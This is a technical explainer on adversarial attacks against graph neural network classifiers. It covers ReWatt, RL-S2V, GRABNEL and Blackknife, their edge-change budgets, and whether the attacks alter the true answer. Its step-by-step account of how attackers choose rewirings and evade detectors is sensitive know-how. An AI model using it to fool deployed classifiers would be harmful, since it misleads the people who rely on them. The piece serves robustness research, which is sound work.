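Ma and colleagues attacked two other Reddit collections, which *A simple yet effective baseline for non-attributed graph classification* (2018) describes as built in a similar way to REDDIT-BINARY. The two-hop limit quickly becomes less restrictive as more of a thread's users have an edge to the same person, the hub. If half do, at least a quarter of all pairs are within two hops. If 80% do, at least 64% are.

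Ma and colleagues show ReWatt's attacks on two sample threads, and every rewiring involves the node with the highest degree in the thread. This small sample suggests that ReWatt is most active around high-degree nodes, where the hop limit restricts it least.

### Film casts

In IMDB-MULTI, the third collection that Ma and colleagues attack, the two-hop limit initially excludes no new edges. Pinar Yanardag and S. V. N. Vishwanathan introduced the collection in 2015. Each graph has actors as nodes and an edge between any two who appeared in the same film, and the task is to predict the genre (comedy, romance or science fiction). According to *Feature-Based Classification of Networks* (2016), each graph is an ego-network, which consists of one central actor, everyone who has worked with that actor, and the links among them. Any two actors without an edge between them are therefore two hops apart,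 through the central actor.

Any two people in an ego-network are at most two hops apart, because both have an edge to the person at the centre. Coupette and colleagues note that the IMDB graphs are ego-networks and the Reddit threads are not. In an IMDB graph, every actor without an edge to a given actor f is therefore a two-hop neighbour of f, so the standard ReWatt can choose from the same new edges as the version without the two-hop limit. If their success rates differ after a single rewiring of these graphs, the cause must be training or chance, not the limit. The limit can affect the second rewiring, but only if the first removed one of the central actor's edges.

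The scarcity of missing edges does restrict an attacker in IMDB-MULTI. Coupette and colleagues report an average density of 0.77, so in a typical graph about three quarters of all node pairs already have an edge. If all the actors in a graph appeared in one film together, every pair has an edge, so no nodes are two hops apart and no valid rewiring is available.

### What hop distance leaves out

Hop distance depends only on which edges exist, not on what they represent. In IMDB-MULTI, an edge means that two actors appeared in the same film, which is public information. Suppose three actors made one film together and share no other credits, so that they form a triangle. Rewiring one of those edges implies that two of them did not appear together and that one of them worked with somebody new. Anyone with access to the cast lists can check both claims. The false credit is no more believable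 if the two newly connected actors share a colleague.

In graphs with several types of node, the two-hop rule can forbid the only changes that make sense. In a database where every edge links a paper to one of its authors, any path alternates between papers and authors, so the nodes two hops from a paper are all papers. An attacker who followed ReWatt's rule could link a paper to another paper, which has no meaning in this database, but could not replace one author with another, because anyone who did not write the paper is at least three hops away from it.

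Blackknife avoids this problem because its same-type rule lets one author node replace another. Gao and colleagues state no hop limit, and their attacker could not apply one anyway, because it sees only the target node's edges and would need the neighbours' edges to find nodes two hops away.

Hop distance also ignores node features. Two accounts that replied to the same post may differ in age, language and every other recorded feature, yet an edge between them satisfies the rule just as an edge between similar accounts would. Gao and colleagues add a penalty based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and train a classifier to recognise altered structures.

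Molecules show most clearly that a new edge can be impossible even when it joins nearby nodes. In propane, a chain of three carbon atoms, each carbon has four bonds, counting those to hydrogen. Moving a hydrogen atom's bond from an end carbon to the middle carbon, which is two hops from the hydrogen, gives the middle carbon five bonds and leaves the end carbon with three, so the result is not a stable molecule. A chemist or a program that counts bonds would reject the altered graph at once.

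Ma and colleagues avoided chemical data for this reason. They note that rewiring, like other edge changes, can produce abnormal structures that make a graph invalid, but they consider this less likely in social networks as long as the changes are subtle. They argue that rewiring is a natural kind of change, citing how evolution rewires protein interactions, but this analogy gives no reason to limit new edges to nodes two hops apart. For other domains, they suggest that an expert could list the abnormal structures and exclude them from the attacker's search, but they leave this to future work.

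## How many rewirings is the attacker allowed?

Edge slides alone can turn any connected graph into any other with the same numbers of nodes and edges, so the two-hop limit cannot keep an attacked graph close to the original. Only the budget does that. The simplest budget is the same number K of rewirings for every graph, but one rewiring moves a quarter of the four edges in Ana's thread and about 0.2% of the edges in an average REDDIT-MULTI-12K thread. Ma and colleagues object to a fixed K for this reason and make the budget proportional to the number of edges, |E|:

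K = p · |E|

Their experiments use rewiring ratios p of 1%, 2% and 3%. The table shows the resulting K for a graph with the average number of edges in each collection.

| Collection | Average edges | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDDIT-MULTI-12K | 457 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| REDDIT-MULTI-5K | 595 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 17.8 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 66 | 0.66 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Ma and colleagues use a fixed budget K of 1, 2 or 3 rewirings to compare ReWatt with RL-S2V, which gives every graph the same budget. For their other comparisons, they set the budget as a ratio p. The smallest budgets under the two rules are not interchangeable, because p = 1% allows less than one rewiring for the average IMDB-MULTI graph but more than three for the average Reddit thread.

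### Two thirds of a rewiring

The number of rewirings must be whole, so a value such as 0.66 has to be rounded, and in IMDB-MULTI the attacker's limit depends on how. For the average graph, rounding down gives 0, 1 and 1 rewirings at the three ratios, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 1, 1 and 2, and rounding up gives 1, 2 and 2.

Ma and colleagues do not say how they round K, and two of their statements suggest different answers. They require the number of rewirings M to satisfy M ≤ K, which implies rounding down. But they also write that the attack stops when the number of actions reaches K, and a program that checks this after each action would allow one rewiring when K is 0.66.

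The results support the more generous reading. Rounding down would rule out any attack at p = 1% on graphs with fewer than 100 edges, probably most of the collection. Yet ReWatt changed the label of 22.3% of the test graphs at p = 1%, the same rate as with K fixed at 1. The two rates are also equal in the preprint, at 23.0%. The simplest explanation is that every graph was allowed at least one rewiring.

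### Should a larger graph get a larger budget?

The proportional rule assumes that a graph with a hundred times as many edges can undergo a hundred times as many rewirings before it looks different. Whether that is true depends on how we test for a difference.

In a thread where everyone replies to one poster, setting the budget K to a fixed fraction p of the edges does not equalize the damage to algebraic connectivity across thread sizes. Moving one replier's edge from the poster to another replier lowers algebraic connectivity from 1 to 0.39 in a thread of 40 users and 39 edges, and from 1 to 0.38 in one of 4,000 users. A single rewiring therefore does about equal damage in both, but at p = 1%, K is 0.39 for the small thread and 40 for the large one.

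A fixed K has the opposite fault. Three rewirings affect 4.5% of the edges in the average IMDB-MULTI graph, which is more than the highest ratio that Ma and colleagues test. Neither rule holds every kind of change constant across graph sizes. The proportional rule holds the share of moved edges constant, but changes in other properties have to be measured separately.

### From rewirings to edge flips

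Most other work on edge attacks counts flips, and each rewiring is two flips, one deletion and one addition. A ratio of p = 3% therefore allows flips equal to 6% of the edges. Ma and colleagues use this conversion to compare ReWatt with RL-S2V, giving RL-S2V 2K flips when ReWatt gets K rewirings.

The final graph can differ from the original by fewer than 2K edges, because rewirings can overlap. For example, joining node 1 to node 5 in the graph of two triangles takes two rewirings, or four flips, but only two edges differ at the end because the first rewiring adds edge 1–4 and the second removes it. Ma and colleagues count every action, while Dai and colleagues limit the net count, which is the number of edges that differ between the original and final graphs. The net count suits a defender who compares two snapshots of a thread, and the action count suits one who has a log of every edit.

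### Budgets that grow with the number of possible edges

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021) uses a much looser rule. Its attack, GRABNEL, queries a graph classifier for its confidence scores and searches for edge changes that lower its confidence in the correct label. By default, GRABNEL may make up to r·n² edge flips, where n is the number of nodes and r is 0.03. This is about 6% of the n(n − 1)/2 possible edges.

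The rule permits more flips relative to the number of existing edges when the graph is sparse. An average graph in the dense COLLAB collection has 74.5 nodes and 2,458 edges, so the rule permits about 167 flips, or 7% of the edge count. An average graph in the sparser PROTEINS collection has 39 nodes and 73 edges, so the rule permits about 46 flips, or 63% of the edge count.

For the average REDDIT-MULTI-5K thread, with 509 nodes and 595 edges, the rule would permit about 7,760 flips, 13 times the number of edges. Wan and colleagues note that a budget based on n² may be too lenient for such sparse graphs, so for this collection they limit flips to 3% of the number of edges. That is about 18 flips for the average thread, half as many as ReWatt may make at p = 3%.

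Their experiments on PROTEINS show how much the looser rule matters. A GCN classified about 72% of the unaltered graphs correctly. The table shows its accuracy after GRABNEL's attack at three values of r, and after a version of the attack that picks each flip by random trial instead of searching with a learned model.

| r | Flips allowed in an average graph | Accuracy after GRABNEL | Accuracy after random trial |
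|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 46 | 10.8% | 10.1% |
| 0.003 | 4.6 | 26.4% | 32.1% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 52.6% | 60.5% |

The guided search has no advantage at the loosest budget. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to the budget itself, which allows so many successful alterations that the choice of search method matters less. A budget this loose also lets the attacker turn a protein's graph into something quite unlike the original, so the low accuracy at r = 0.03 is weak evidence that small changes fool the model, much weaker than the result at r = 0.001.

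The budget is a maximum, and both attacks are designed to use fewer changes when possible. ReWatt stops as soon as the label changes. GRABNEL commits to one flip at a time and continues only if the attack has not yet succeeded. The average number of changes in successful attacks can therefore be more informative than the number allowed.

### Limits on individual nodes

A budget for the whole graph lets an attacker use all of it on a few nodes. The average user in REDDIT-MULTI-5K has 2.3 edges, so the 17.8 rewirings allowed at p = 3% are enough to rewire every edge of seven such users.

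*Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) uses two limits for graph classification, one on the total number of edge changes and one on the changes at each node. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) uses the same two limits when testing whether a prediction about a node can change. Both papers develop ways to certify predictions, but a certificate holds only for the budget it assumes.

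Per-node limits don't suit rewiring well. A rewiring (f, s, t) changes two edges at f and one each at s and t, so a limit of one flip per node would forbid every rewiring. A limit on changes in degree would not restrict rewirings at f at all, because f's degree stays the same however many of its edges the attacker moves.

ReWatt does not limit the number of changes at each node. In Ma and colleagues' two sample threads, every rewiring involves the node with the highest degree, so a cap on changes at that node would have limited the whole attack.

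When an attack targets a single node's label, papers usually limit the number of changes per target. Dai and colleagues allow one deletion within two hops of the target. Trying every such deletion lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to 70.7%. They report that two changes would bring accuracy to 60% or lower on their citation graphs, but they reject that budget because the nodes have few edges and losing two could change a node's correct label.

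A percentage can make a budget for one target sound smaller than it is. In tests on the CLUSTER dataset, *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) uses budgets from 0.2% to 2%, which amount to 4 to 40 edge changes on average, all aimed at one node's prediction.

A budget can also count additions and deletions differently. *ATEX-CF* (2026) explains a GNN's prediction by finding a few edge changes that would alter it, with a budget of 5 or 10. The more of the budget each addition uses, the more the method relies on deletions, and it stops adding edges once a single addition would exceed the whole budget. Such a budget could describe a Reddit participant better than a plain count does, since participants can add replies but cannot remove other people's. ReWatt always makes one addition for each deletion, however hard either would be in practice.

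The next table shows the budgets that the main rules give for an average IMDB-MULTI graph (13 nodes, 66 edges) and an average REDDIT-MULTI-5K thread, converted to flips and not rounded. The last row is the largest budget that Lukas Gosch and colleagues use in a study of node labels, discussed below.

| Rule | Flips in IMDB-MULTI graph | Flips in REDDIT-MULTI-5K thread |
|---|---|---|
| One deletion per target node | 1 | 1 |
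| Three rewirings per graph | 6 | 6 |
| Rewirings equal to 1% of the edges | 1.3 | 11.9 |
| Rewirings equal to 3% of the edges | 4.0 | 35.7 |
| Flips equal to 3% of the edges | 2.0 | 17.8 |
| Flips equal to 3% of n² | 5.1 | 7,760 |
| Degree plus two, for one average node | 12.1 | 4.3 |

One attack with a "3% budget" can thus be allowed more than 400 times as many rewirings as another on the same thread. The last rule also reverses which of the two graphs gets the larger budget, because an actor in the small, dense graph has more edges than a user in the large, sparse one.

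### When one edge changes the right answer

The budget is usually kept small because a small change to the graph should not change the correct answer. In Dai and colleagues' task of counting connected components, even a budget of one edge can't guarantee this, because adding or removing a single edge can merge two components or split one.

Rewiring can also change the correct answer. If the attacker replaces Dev's edge to Eli with one to Ben, Ana's thread splits into two components, and a classifier that changes its answer from one to two is correct. ReWatt's definition of success would still count this as a successful attack.

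Wan and colleagues repeat the task, allowing one edge flip per graph. Before querying the classifier, they check the answer directly, as Dai and colleagues do, and reject any flip that changes the number of components. No program can check a thread's topic from its edges in this way.

### How often does a permitted change alter the most likely class?

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) measured the problem for node labels on graphs they generated from known rules. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, and a coin flip assigns each node to one of two classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they belong to the same class and 0.15% if they don't. A typical node therefore has about three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, which roughly matches the citation graph Cora. Each node's features are random numbers centred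 on its class's average.

Because the rules are known, Gosch and colleagues can compute a node's most probable class from its features and edges, and they use this as a reference classifier. If an attack changes the reference classifier's answer, the graph now contains better evidence for the other class, so a model that changes its prediction has not made a mistake.

A few edges matter so much because each neighbour is strong evidence of a node's class. An edge is 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely between nodes of the same class as between nodes of different classes, so each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by about 4.2. For a node with three neighbours from class A and one from class B, the edges favour A by about 4.2², or 18 to 1. Two new edges to class B bring these odds back to even, so the classification then depends on the node's features.

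Gosch and colleagues tested this by adding a new node to a graph, connecting it to extra nodes from the other class, and checking whether its most probable class changed. They did this 1,000 times on each of ten graphs for each setting of the features. Each column below is for a different distance between the two classes' average features, measured in standard deviations.

| | Distance 0.1 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 5 |
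|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy without edges | 50.8% | 68.4% | 83.4% | 99.3% |
| Class changes after 1 added edge | 14.3% | 9.1% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| After 2 | 35.9% | 25.7% | 14.1% | 0.7% |
| After 4 | 76.5% | 66.6% | 47.0% | 3.4% |
| After as many as the node's degree | 75.7% | 55.4% | 39.6% | 3.2% |
| After the degree plus two | 100% | 99.4% | 80.5% | 9.1% |

Even a large budget of edge changes is unlikely to change the right answer if the features alone nearly determine the class. But when the edges carry much of the information, which is also when an edge attack is most interesting, small budgets allow many changes that alter it.

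The study did not test rewiring, but its model can be used to estimate the effect. Moving one of a node's edges from a neighbour in its own class to a node in the other class removes evidence for the node's class and adds evidence against it. This shifts the odds by a factor of about 4.2², as much as two added edges do. Where such a move is possible, one rewiring should therefore change the most probable class about as often as two additions do, in roughly a quarter of cases at distance 1.

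Gosch and colleagues also find many true adversarial examples within the same budgets. By their definition, the model must classify the original node correctly, the reference classifier's prediction must stay the same after the change, and the model's prediction must change. ReWatt's success criterion includes only the last condition. Wan and colleagues also meet the first, because they attack only graphs that the model originally classifies correctly.

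The study also finds the opposite error, over-robustness, in which a model keeps its old answer after the right answer has changed. For a GCN at distance 0.5, with as many changes allowed as the node has edges, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the apparent robustness to a weak attack and 11.4% of that to Nettack, a stronger attack. A test that rewards a model for never changing its answer within the budget can therefore favour a model that fails to respond to real evidence.

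Later work heeds the warning to different degrees. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* cites the study when it cautions that attacks with larger budgets than its own would run a high risk of changing the right answer. *AHSG* (2024) presents an attack on node classifiers designed to preserve a node's main meaning, and checks it on synthetic graphs with the same kind of reference classifier. The attack changes fewer of the reference classifier's answers than rival attacks do, but that result is only relative to those attacks. The paper also attacks real graphs with budgets of 5% to 20% of the edges, where no such reference is available.

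*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) instead argues that if the flips are a small fraction of the edges and the attack changes the nodes' text only slightly, the graph's overall homophily (the tendency of linked nodes to be alike) can change only a little. It calls this a formal guarantee of stealthiness. But an average over the whole graph can hide a large change at one node. Replacing all four edges of a typical paper in Cora takes eight flips, about 0.15% of the graph's 5,278 edges. Overall homophily would barely change, but the evidence about that paper's subject could reverse completely.

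### What counts as the right answer for a thread?

The percentages for node labels do not apply directly to whole graphs. A node in the synthetic graphs has about four edges, so two changes alter much of the structural evidence about its class. A Reddit thread has hundreds of edges, so its topic may depend less on any two of them.

Unlike a component count, the label of a Reddit thread does not depend on the edges. It records the forum where people posted the thread, so a thread from "worldnews" is still from "worldnews" after Eli moves a reply. In that sense, ReWatt's rewirings never change the true label, whatever the budget.

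Rewirings can, however, change which forum the graph most resembles. Suppose that threads in one forum usually centre on a single poster and threads in another form long chains. Enough rewirings could turn the first shape into the second, and even the best possible classifier would then choose the wrong forum if it used only the edges. The attack's success would show that edges are easy to falsify, but it would not reveal a defect in the GNN. Ma and colleagues' success rates combine such cases with those that do reveal a defect. Separating them would require a reference classifier for threads, like the one Gosch and colleagues have for synthetic graphs.

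## How does an attacker choose which edges to rewire?

Even with a small budget, an attacker has far too many options to try one by one. In the thread where 390 people reply only to one poster, the attacker can choose from 390 × 389 = 151,710 first rewirings. At p = 3%, the attacker may make 11 rewirings, and the number of possible sequences has more than 50 digits.

Published attacks replace this exhaustive search with a guided one, and the guidance depends on what the attacker can learn about the classifier. ReWatt uses only the classifier's predicted labels. GRABNEL, the attack by Wan and colleagues, uses the probability the classifier assigns to each label. Blackknife gets no output from the classifier, so it uses a substitute model.

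### ReWatt: trial and error with labels

ReWatt uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually adjusts its choices to earn more. Ma and colleagues treat the attack on one graph as a series of steps. The state is the graph as it currently stands, with all rewirings so far. An action is any valid rewiring (f, s, t) in that graph, and carrying it out produces the next state. The attacker then submits the new graph to the classifier and compares its label with the original graph's label. The reward for the step is

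1 if the label has changed, −1/K if it has not

where K is the budget. The attack stops when the label changes or when the attacker has used all K rewirings.

With K = 10, an attack that succeeds on its third rewiring earns a total reward of 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. One that succeeds on the tenth earns 0.1, and one that never succeeds earns −1. The attacker therefore has a reason to finish early, and the total penalty for failure is the same in small and large graphs.

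Ma and colleagues also tried a fixed penalty of 0.5 per failed step, which worked less well. The total penalty for a failed attack is then 1.5 on a graph with a budget of three and 8.5 on a graph with a budget of 17, so large graphs that resist attack can dominate the training. An attack that succeeds on the fourth rewiring also receives a negative total reward, −0.5.

Ma and colleagues choose each rewiring based only on the current graph, although the best choice could in principle depend on every earlier rewiring. They reason that the attack ends as soon as the graph gets a new label, so every intermediate graph still has the original label and the attacker can treat it as a new graph to attack.

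The current graph does not show how many rewirings the attacker has left, though the best choice can depend on that number. An attacker with ten left can make one that helps only in combination with later ones, while an attacker with one left needs it to succeed immediately.

### Choosing an edge, an end and a new neighbour

The rule that picks actions is called a policy. ReWatt's policy gives each valid rewiring a probability, which it builds up from three choices:

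p(rewiring) = p(edge) · p(f, given the edge) · p(t, given the edge and f)

ReWatt uses its own GCN, separate from the classifier under attack, to compute a vector for each node and one for the whole graph. For every edge, it combines the vectors of the two end nodes, attaches the graph's vector and feeds the result to a small neural network that outputs a score. Softmax converts the scores of all edges into probabilities, and ReWatt draws an edge at random according to these probabilities.

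Another small network scores the two ends of that edge, and the attacker makes a second draw to choose which end becomes f. Node f keeps its degree, while the other end, s, loses a neighbour. A last network scores all the two-hop neighbours of f, and the attacker draws t from them.

In Ana's thread, suppose the attacker picks the edge between Dev and Eli with probability 0.4, then picks Eli as f with probability 0.7. Ana is Eli's only two-hop neighbour, so t must be Ana. The probability of the rewiring (Eli, Dev, Ana) is 0.4 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.28.

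Splitting the choice reduces computation. In the thread with 390 repliers, the attacker scores 390 edges, two ends and 389 possible new neighbours, for a total of 781 items instead of 151,710 possible rewirings. However, if the poster is selected as f, no valid t exists, because the poster has an edge to everyone and so has no two-hop neighbours. Ma and colleagues give no rule for this case.

A policy gradient method trains the networks by adjusting their weights after an attack, making choices that led to high total rewards more probable and choices that led to low ones less probable. Until the label changes, every rewiring receives the same reward of −1/K, whether it brought the classifier close to a different answer or had no effect. The policy therefore needs many attacks to learn which kinds of rewiring tend to precede a success.

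### Why one trained policy serves many graphs

In ReWatt, the attacker's GCN applies the same weights at every node, and the scoring networks apply the same weights to every candidate, so the policy can handle a graph of any size. If the classifier makes similar mistakes on similar structures, a strategy that worked on some threads should also work on others.

Ma and colleagues therefore split each collection into three parts. For the Reddit collections, they use 90% of the threads to train the classifier, 8% to train the attacker and 2% to test the attack. In REDDIT-MULTI-5K, that gives the attacker about 400 threads. For the much smaller IMDB-MULTI, the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%. The attacker's training data does not need correct labels, because the reward depends only on whether the prediction changes.

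On a test graph, the attacker needs the original label and one more after each rewiring, which comes to at most about 18 labels for the average REDDIT-MULTI-5K thread at p = 3%. But training the attacker can take about 7,000 labels for a single pass over the 400 training threads, and Ma and colleagues do not report how many passes they made. They define each attacker for one given classifier, so an attacker facing a different classifier would presumably have to train again.

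### RL-S2V: flips, with a reward only at the end

A year before ReWatt, Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning in an attack called RL-S2V, which gets its node vectors from a GNN called structure2vec (S2V). In each step, RL-S2V picks one node and then another. It deletes the edge between them if there is one and adds an edge otherwise. In a thread of 391 users, picking the nodes one at a time requires 781 scores, while scoring every pair would require 76,245.

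RL-S2V chooses by Q-learning. A Q-function estimates the final reward that a choice will lead to if all later choices are the best available, and the attacker takes the choice with the highest estimate. RL-S2V needs one function for each half of an action, linked by

Q₁(G, u) = max over v of Q₂(G, u, v)

so a first node u is only as good as the best partner v that could follow it. Dai and colleagues also tried advantage actor–critic, a method closer to ReWatt's policy gradient, and found Q-learning more stable.

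They considered using a separate Q-function for each step, so that a choice could depend on the remaining budget, but found that one pair of functions for all steps was usually enough. This is only weak support for ReWatt's similar simplification, because at least one of the experiments may not have tested it. When Wan and colleagues repeated that experiment on whole graphs, they allowed a single edge change to match the original setting, which left no remaining budget to track.

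An RL-S2V attack always lasts m steps. The reward is zero until the last step, when it is 1 if the classifier is wrong and −1 if it is right. An attacker who needs fewer changes can use the remaining steps on dummy edges that have no effect. But if the classifier is wrong after the first flip and right after the last, the reward is still −1, whereas ReWatt would have stopped at the first success.

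Ma and colleagues offer two reasons why ReWatt outperforms RL-S2V in their tests. The first is that ReWatt's reward encourages short attacks. The second is that ReWatt always pairs an addition with a deletion, while RL-S2V is biased towards additions because most pairs of nodes in a sparse graph have no edge. In the average REDDIT-MULTI-12K thread, only 0.6% of node pairs have an edge.

The argument about sparse graphs cannot explain the result on IMDB-MULTI, where ReWatt's lead is largest. Most pairs of nodes in those graphs are connected, so picking two nodes at random would usually delete an edge. The two attacks also differ in their learning method, so it is hard to attribute the lead to any single design feature.

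RL-S2V provides better evidence than ReWatt that a learned policy can transfer. Dai and colleagues trained it on 1,500 random graphs, where it could query a classifier that counts components, and then applied it to 150 new graphs without any queries. For graphs of 15 to 20 nodes and a three-layer classifier, accuracy fell from 97.3% to 40.0% on the new graphs, compared with 98.2% to 41.9% on the training graphs. The policy had evidently found a weakness common to many graphs. With a five-layer classifier, accuracy on the new graphs fell only from 97.3% to 92.0%.

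### GRABNEL: a cheap model of the attack loss

GRABNEL has no training phase and starts afresh on every graph. It can do so because the classifier's probabilities contain more information than its label. Wan and colleagues combine them into an attack loss:

loss = log(highest probability of any wrong label) − log(probability of the correct label)

The attack succeeds when the loss rises above zero. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 and the next most likely label 0.2, so the loss is −1.25. If a flip changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3, the loss rises to −0.69. The predicted label is still the same, so ReWatt would record only a failure, but a GRABNEL attacker can tell from the loss that the flip helped.

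GRABNEL uses Bayesian optimisation to keep the number of queries low. This technique fits a lightweight statistical model to the results so far and uses it to decide what to test next. GRABNEL's model predicts the attack loss of an altered graph. This is easier than predicting the right label for graphs in general, because all the altered graphs are variations on the same one.

Weisfeiler–Lehman relabelling turns each graph into the list of numbers the model needs. In each round, every node gets a new label based on its old label and its neighbours' labels, and the features are the counts of each label. If everyone in Ana's thread starts with the same label, one round separates people by their number of neighbours. The thread has three people with one neighbour, one with two and one with three. Moving Eli's edge from Dev to Ana changes this to four people with one neighbour and one with four.

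Wan and colleagues found that one round works well. But if all nodes start with the same label, one round cannot distinguish graphs that have the same list of degrees. A double edge swap preserves every node's degree, so the model would predict the same loss before and after any such swap, even one that broke up the graph's communities. More rounds or informative node features would help the model distinguish these graphs.

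GRABNEL predicts the loss as a weighted sum of the counts. There can be more distinct labels than queries, so the regression uses a prior that pushes most weights towards zero. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Wan and colleagues compared it with a Gaussian process, a more flexible model whose computation time grows with the cube of the number of queries. They found little difference in accuracy except on PROTEINS, where the Gaussian process was arguably better.

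The search itself proceeds in stages, one for each flip in the budget:

1. The attacker queries a few random graphs that differ from the current base graph by one flip, and fits the model to their losses.
2. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most promising candidates, looks for flips with a high expected improvement. This score favours graphs with a high predicted loss and graphs whose loss is still uncertain.
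3. The attacker queries the best candidates, stops if one of them fools the classifier, and otherwise refits the model with the new results.
4. When the stage has used its share of the queries, the attacker keeps the flip that raised the loss most, and the altered graph becomes the base for the next stage.

In GRABNEL, a later stage can undo an earlier edge flip. The genetic algorithm varies a flip by keeping one of its two nodes and replacing the other, on the assumption that if a change at one node helped, another change there may help too. It adapts an attack by Dai and colleagues in which the classifier had to evaluate every candidate. GRABNEL uses a surrogate model, which takes little compute, to evaluate up to 500 candidates and sends only the best five to the classifier.

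The search uses 40 queries for each allowed flip, up to 20,000 per graph. That is about 700 queries for the average REDDIT-MULTI-5K thread. The thread has about 129,000 pairs of nodes, so the 40 queries in each stage test only about 0.03% of the possible flips. The same search works for rewirings, with or without the two-hop limit, using triples of nodes as candidates.

### How much does the search model help?

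Results on COLLAB roughly separate the benefit of stages from that of the model. Wan and colleagues measured how far each search lowered a GCN's accuracy on these graphs, which was about 80% before any attack.

| Search | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Random flips, all at once | 67.0% |
| Genetic algorithm that queries the classifier | 58.6% |
| Random flips, one kept per stage | 49.8% |
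| GRABNEL (stages and model) | 35.4% |

About half of GRABNEL's advantage over random flips comes from keeping one flip at a time, and the rest comes from the model. The exact split is uncertain because the results of the last two searches varied by several percentage points between the three runs.

Random search is also more effective than some earlier papers suggest. Wan and colleagues point out that Dai and colleagues' random baseline queried the classifier only once per graph. Wan's group repeated the component-counting task on graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, and random search became a very strong baseline when allowed up to 400 queries. This is expected because a graph of 20 nodes has only 190 node pairs, and 400 random queries will try most of them. GRABNEL still outperformed both random search and RL-S2V while using at most 100 queries per graph. RL-S2V needed orders of magnitude more queries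 in total, mostly for training.

### Blackknife: no queries, but known labels

Blackknife attacks node classifiers on heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node and edge. Gao and colleagues use three such graphs. The classifier predicts the research area of papers in ACM, the research area of authors in DBLP, and the genre of films in IMDB. This IMDB is a single graph of 11,616 nodes, unrelated to the many small graphs in IMDB-MULTI. Gao and colleagues randomly choose 10% of the papers, authors or films as targets.

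The attacker prepares the changes without querying the victim classifier. The attacker knows each target's true label, its direct neighbours, and the types of the edges between them. The attacker also knows the features of the target, those neighbours, and some possible new neighbours, but cannot see the rest of the graph. Knowing the true labels is a considerable advantage that a real attacker may not have, because a classifier is most useful where nobody has labelled the nodes yet.

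#### The substitute model

The attacker combines the visible parts of the graph around all the targets and trains a substitute GNN on them to predict the targets' labels. Each target contributes only a small star, which is the target linked to its neighbours, but stars overlap when two targets share a neighbour. The substitute uses a separate weight matrix for each type of edge, so an author and a subject, for example, can influence a paper in different ways.

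Gao and colleagues trained an independent model on one-hop neighbourhoods to check whether such a narrow view contains enough information. The model's test accuracy was 91.8% on ACM, 79.5% on DBLP and 56.4% on IMDB. They also prove that, under certain conditions, different local structures can produce different vectors for the target. The attack depends on the substitute making the same mistakes as the victim, which neither result guarantees and only the attack's success on real victims can show.

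#### From fractional edges to whole rewirings

For each target, the attacker lists the existing edges as candidates for deletion and some missing edges as candidates for addition. New neighbours must have a valid type and resemble the target's existing neighbours of that type. Only the most similar 5% of all nodes of the type qualify. The list has no two-hop rule.

Blackknife then lets edges be partly present. Each candidate i has a selection value sᵢ between 0 and 1, and the edge's weight in the substitute is

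wᵢ = bᵢ + (1 − 2bᵢ)·sᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 for an existing edge and 0 for a missing one. Raising sᵢ to 0.3 lowers an existing edge's weight from 1 to 0.7 and raises a missing edge's weight from 0 to 0.3. Because the weights vary smoothly, the attacker can compute gradients that show how each small change would affect the substitute's prediction.

The attacker tries to raise the substitute's highest score for a wrong label relative to its score for the true label. This objective is much like GRABNEL's attack loss, except that the scores come from the substitute. After each gradient step, the attacker corrects the selection values to keep them within the budget of c rewirings and to balance deletions and additions of each edge type. Finally, the attacker deletes up to c edges with the highest selection values and pairs each deletion with an addition of the same type.

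Two further terms in the objective make the changes harder to detect. One penalises new neighbours that are less similar to the target than the old ones. The other rewards changes that a second model classifies as unaltered structure. Gao and colleagues update this model and the rewirings in turn, so each adapts to improvements in the other. On IMDB, a stronger similarity penalty clearly lowers the success rate, so the attacker has to balance success against the risk of detection.

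#### Results

The success rate is the share of targets that the victim model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested five victim models on each dataset with budgets of one, two and three rewirings per target. They compared Blackknife with RL-S2V and with HGAttack and GHAttack, two attacks designed for heterogeneous graphs, and allowed each competing attack two flips for every rewiring. Blackknife had the highest average success rate in 41 of the 45 comparisons.

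The table shows results for one victim model, HGT, which adapts the transformer architecture to heterogeneous graphs. The figures for random rewiring are calculated from its reported gaps with Blackknife.

| Dataset | Blackknife, 1 rewiring | Blackknife, 2 | Blackknife, 3 | Random rewiring, 3 | Best rival, 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 33.0% | 68.5% | 84.3% | 31.8% | 40.8% |
| DBLP | 42.8% | 60.5% | 69.0% | 41.0% | 59.2% |
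| IMDB | 44.8% | 51.5% | 63.0% | 38.8% | 50.2% |

Blackknife's lead over random rewiring is good evidence that the substitute helps it choose edges, because both make the same number of rewirings. Comparisons with RL-S2V and HGAttack are weaker evidence, because random rewiring beat RL-S2V on ACM and IMDB, and HGAttack on DBLP and IMDB. Some of Blackknife's lead over these two methods may therefore come from their being poorly suited to this task.

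Blackknife lost four comparisons, three of them on ACM with SeHGNN as the victim model. In that setting, with a budget of three, HGAttack reached 95.2% and Blackknife reached 75.5%. The fourth loss was to GHAttack on DBLP, with RE-GNN as the victim model and a budget of one.

Gao and colleagues also tested three defences with a budget of three. Removing added edges between dissimilar nodes lowered the attack's success rate against HGT on ACM only from 84.3% to 83.3%. This filter has little to remove because the attacker chooses new neighbours that are similar to the old ones. A detector trained to recognise altered neighbourhoods reduced the rate to 64.7% on ACM, 51.0% on DBLP and 44.8% on IMDB.

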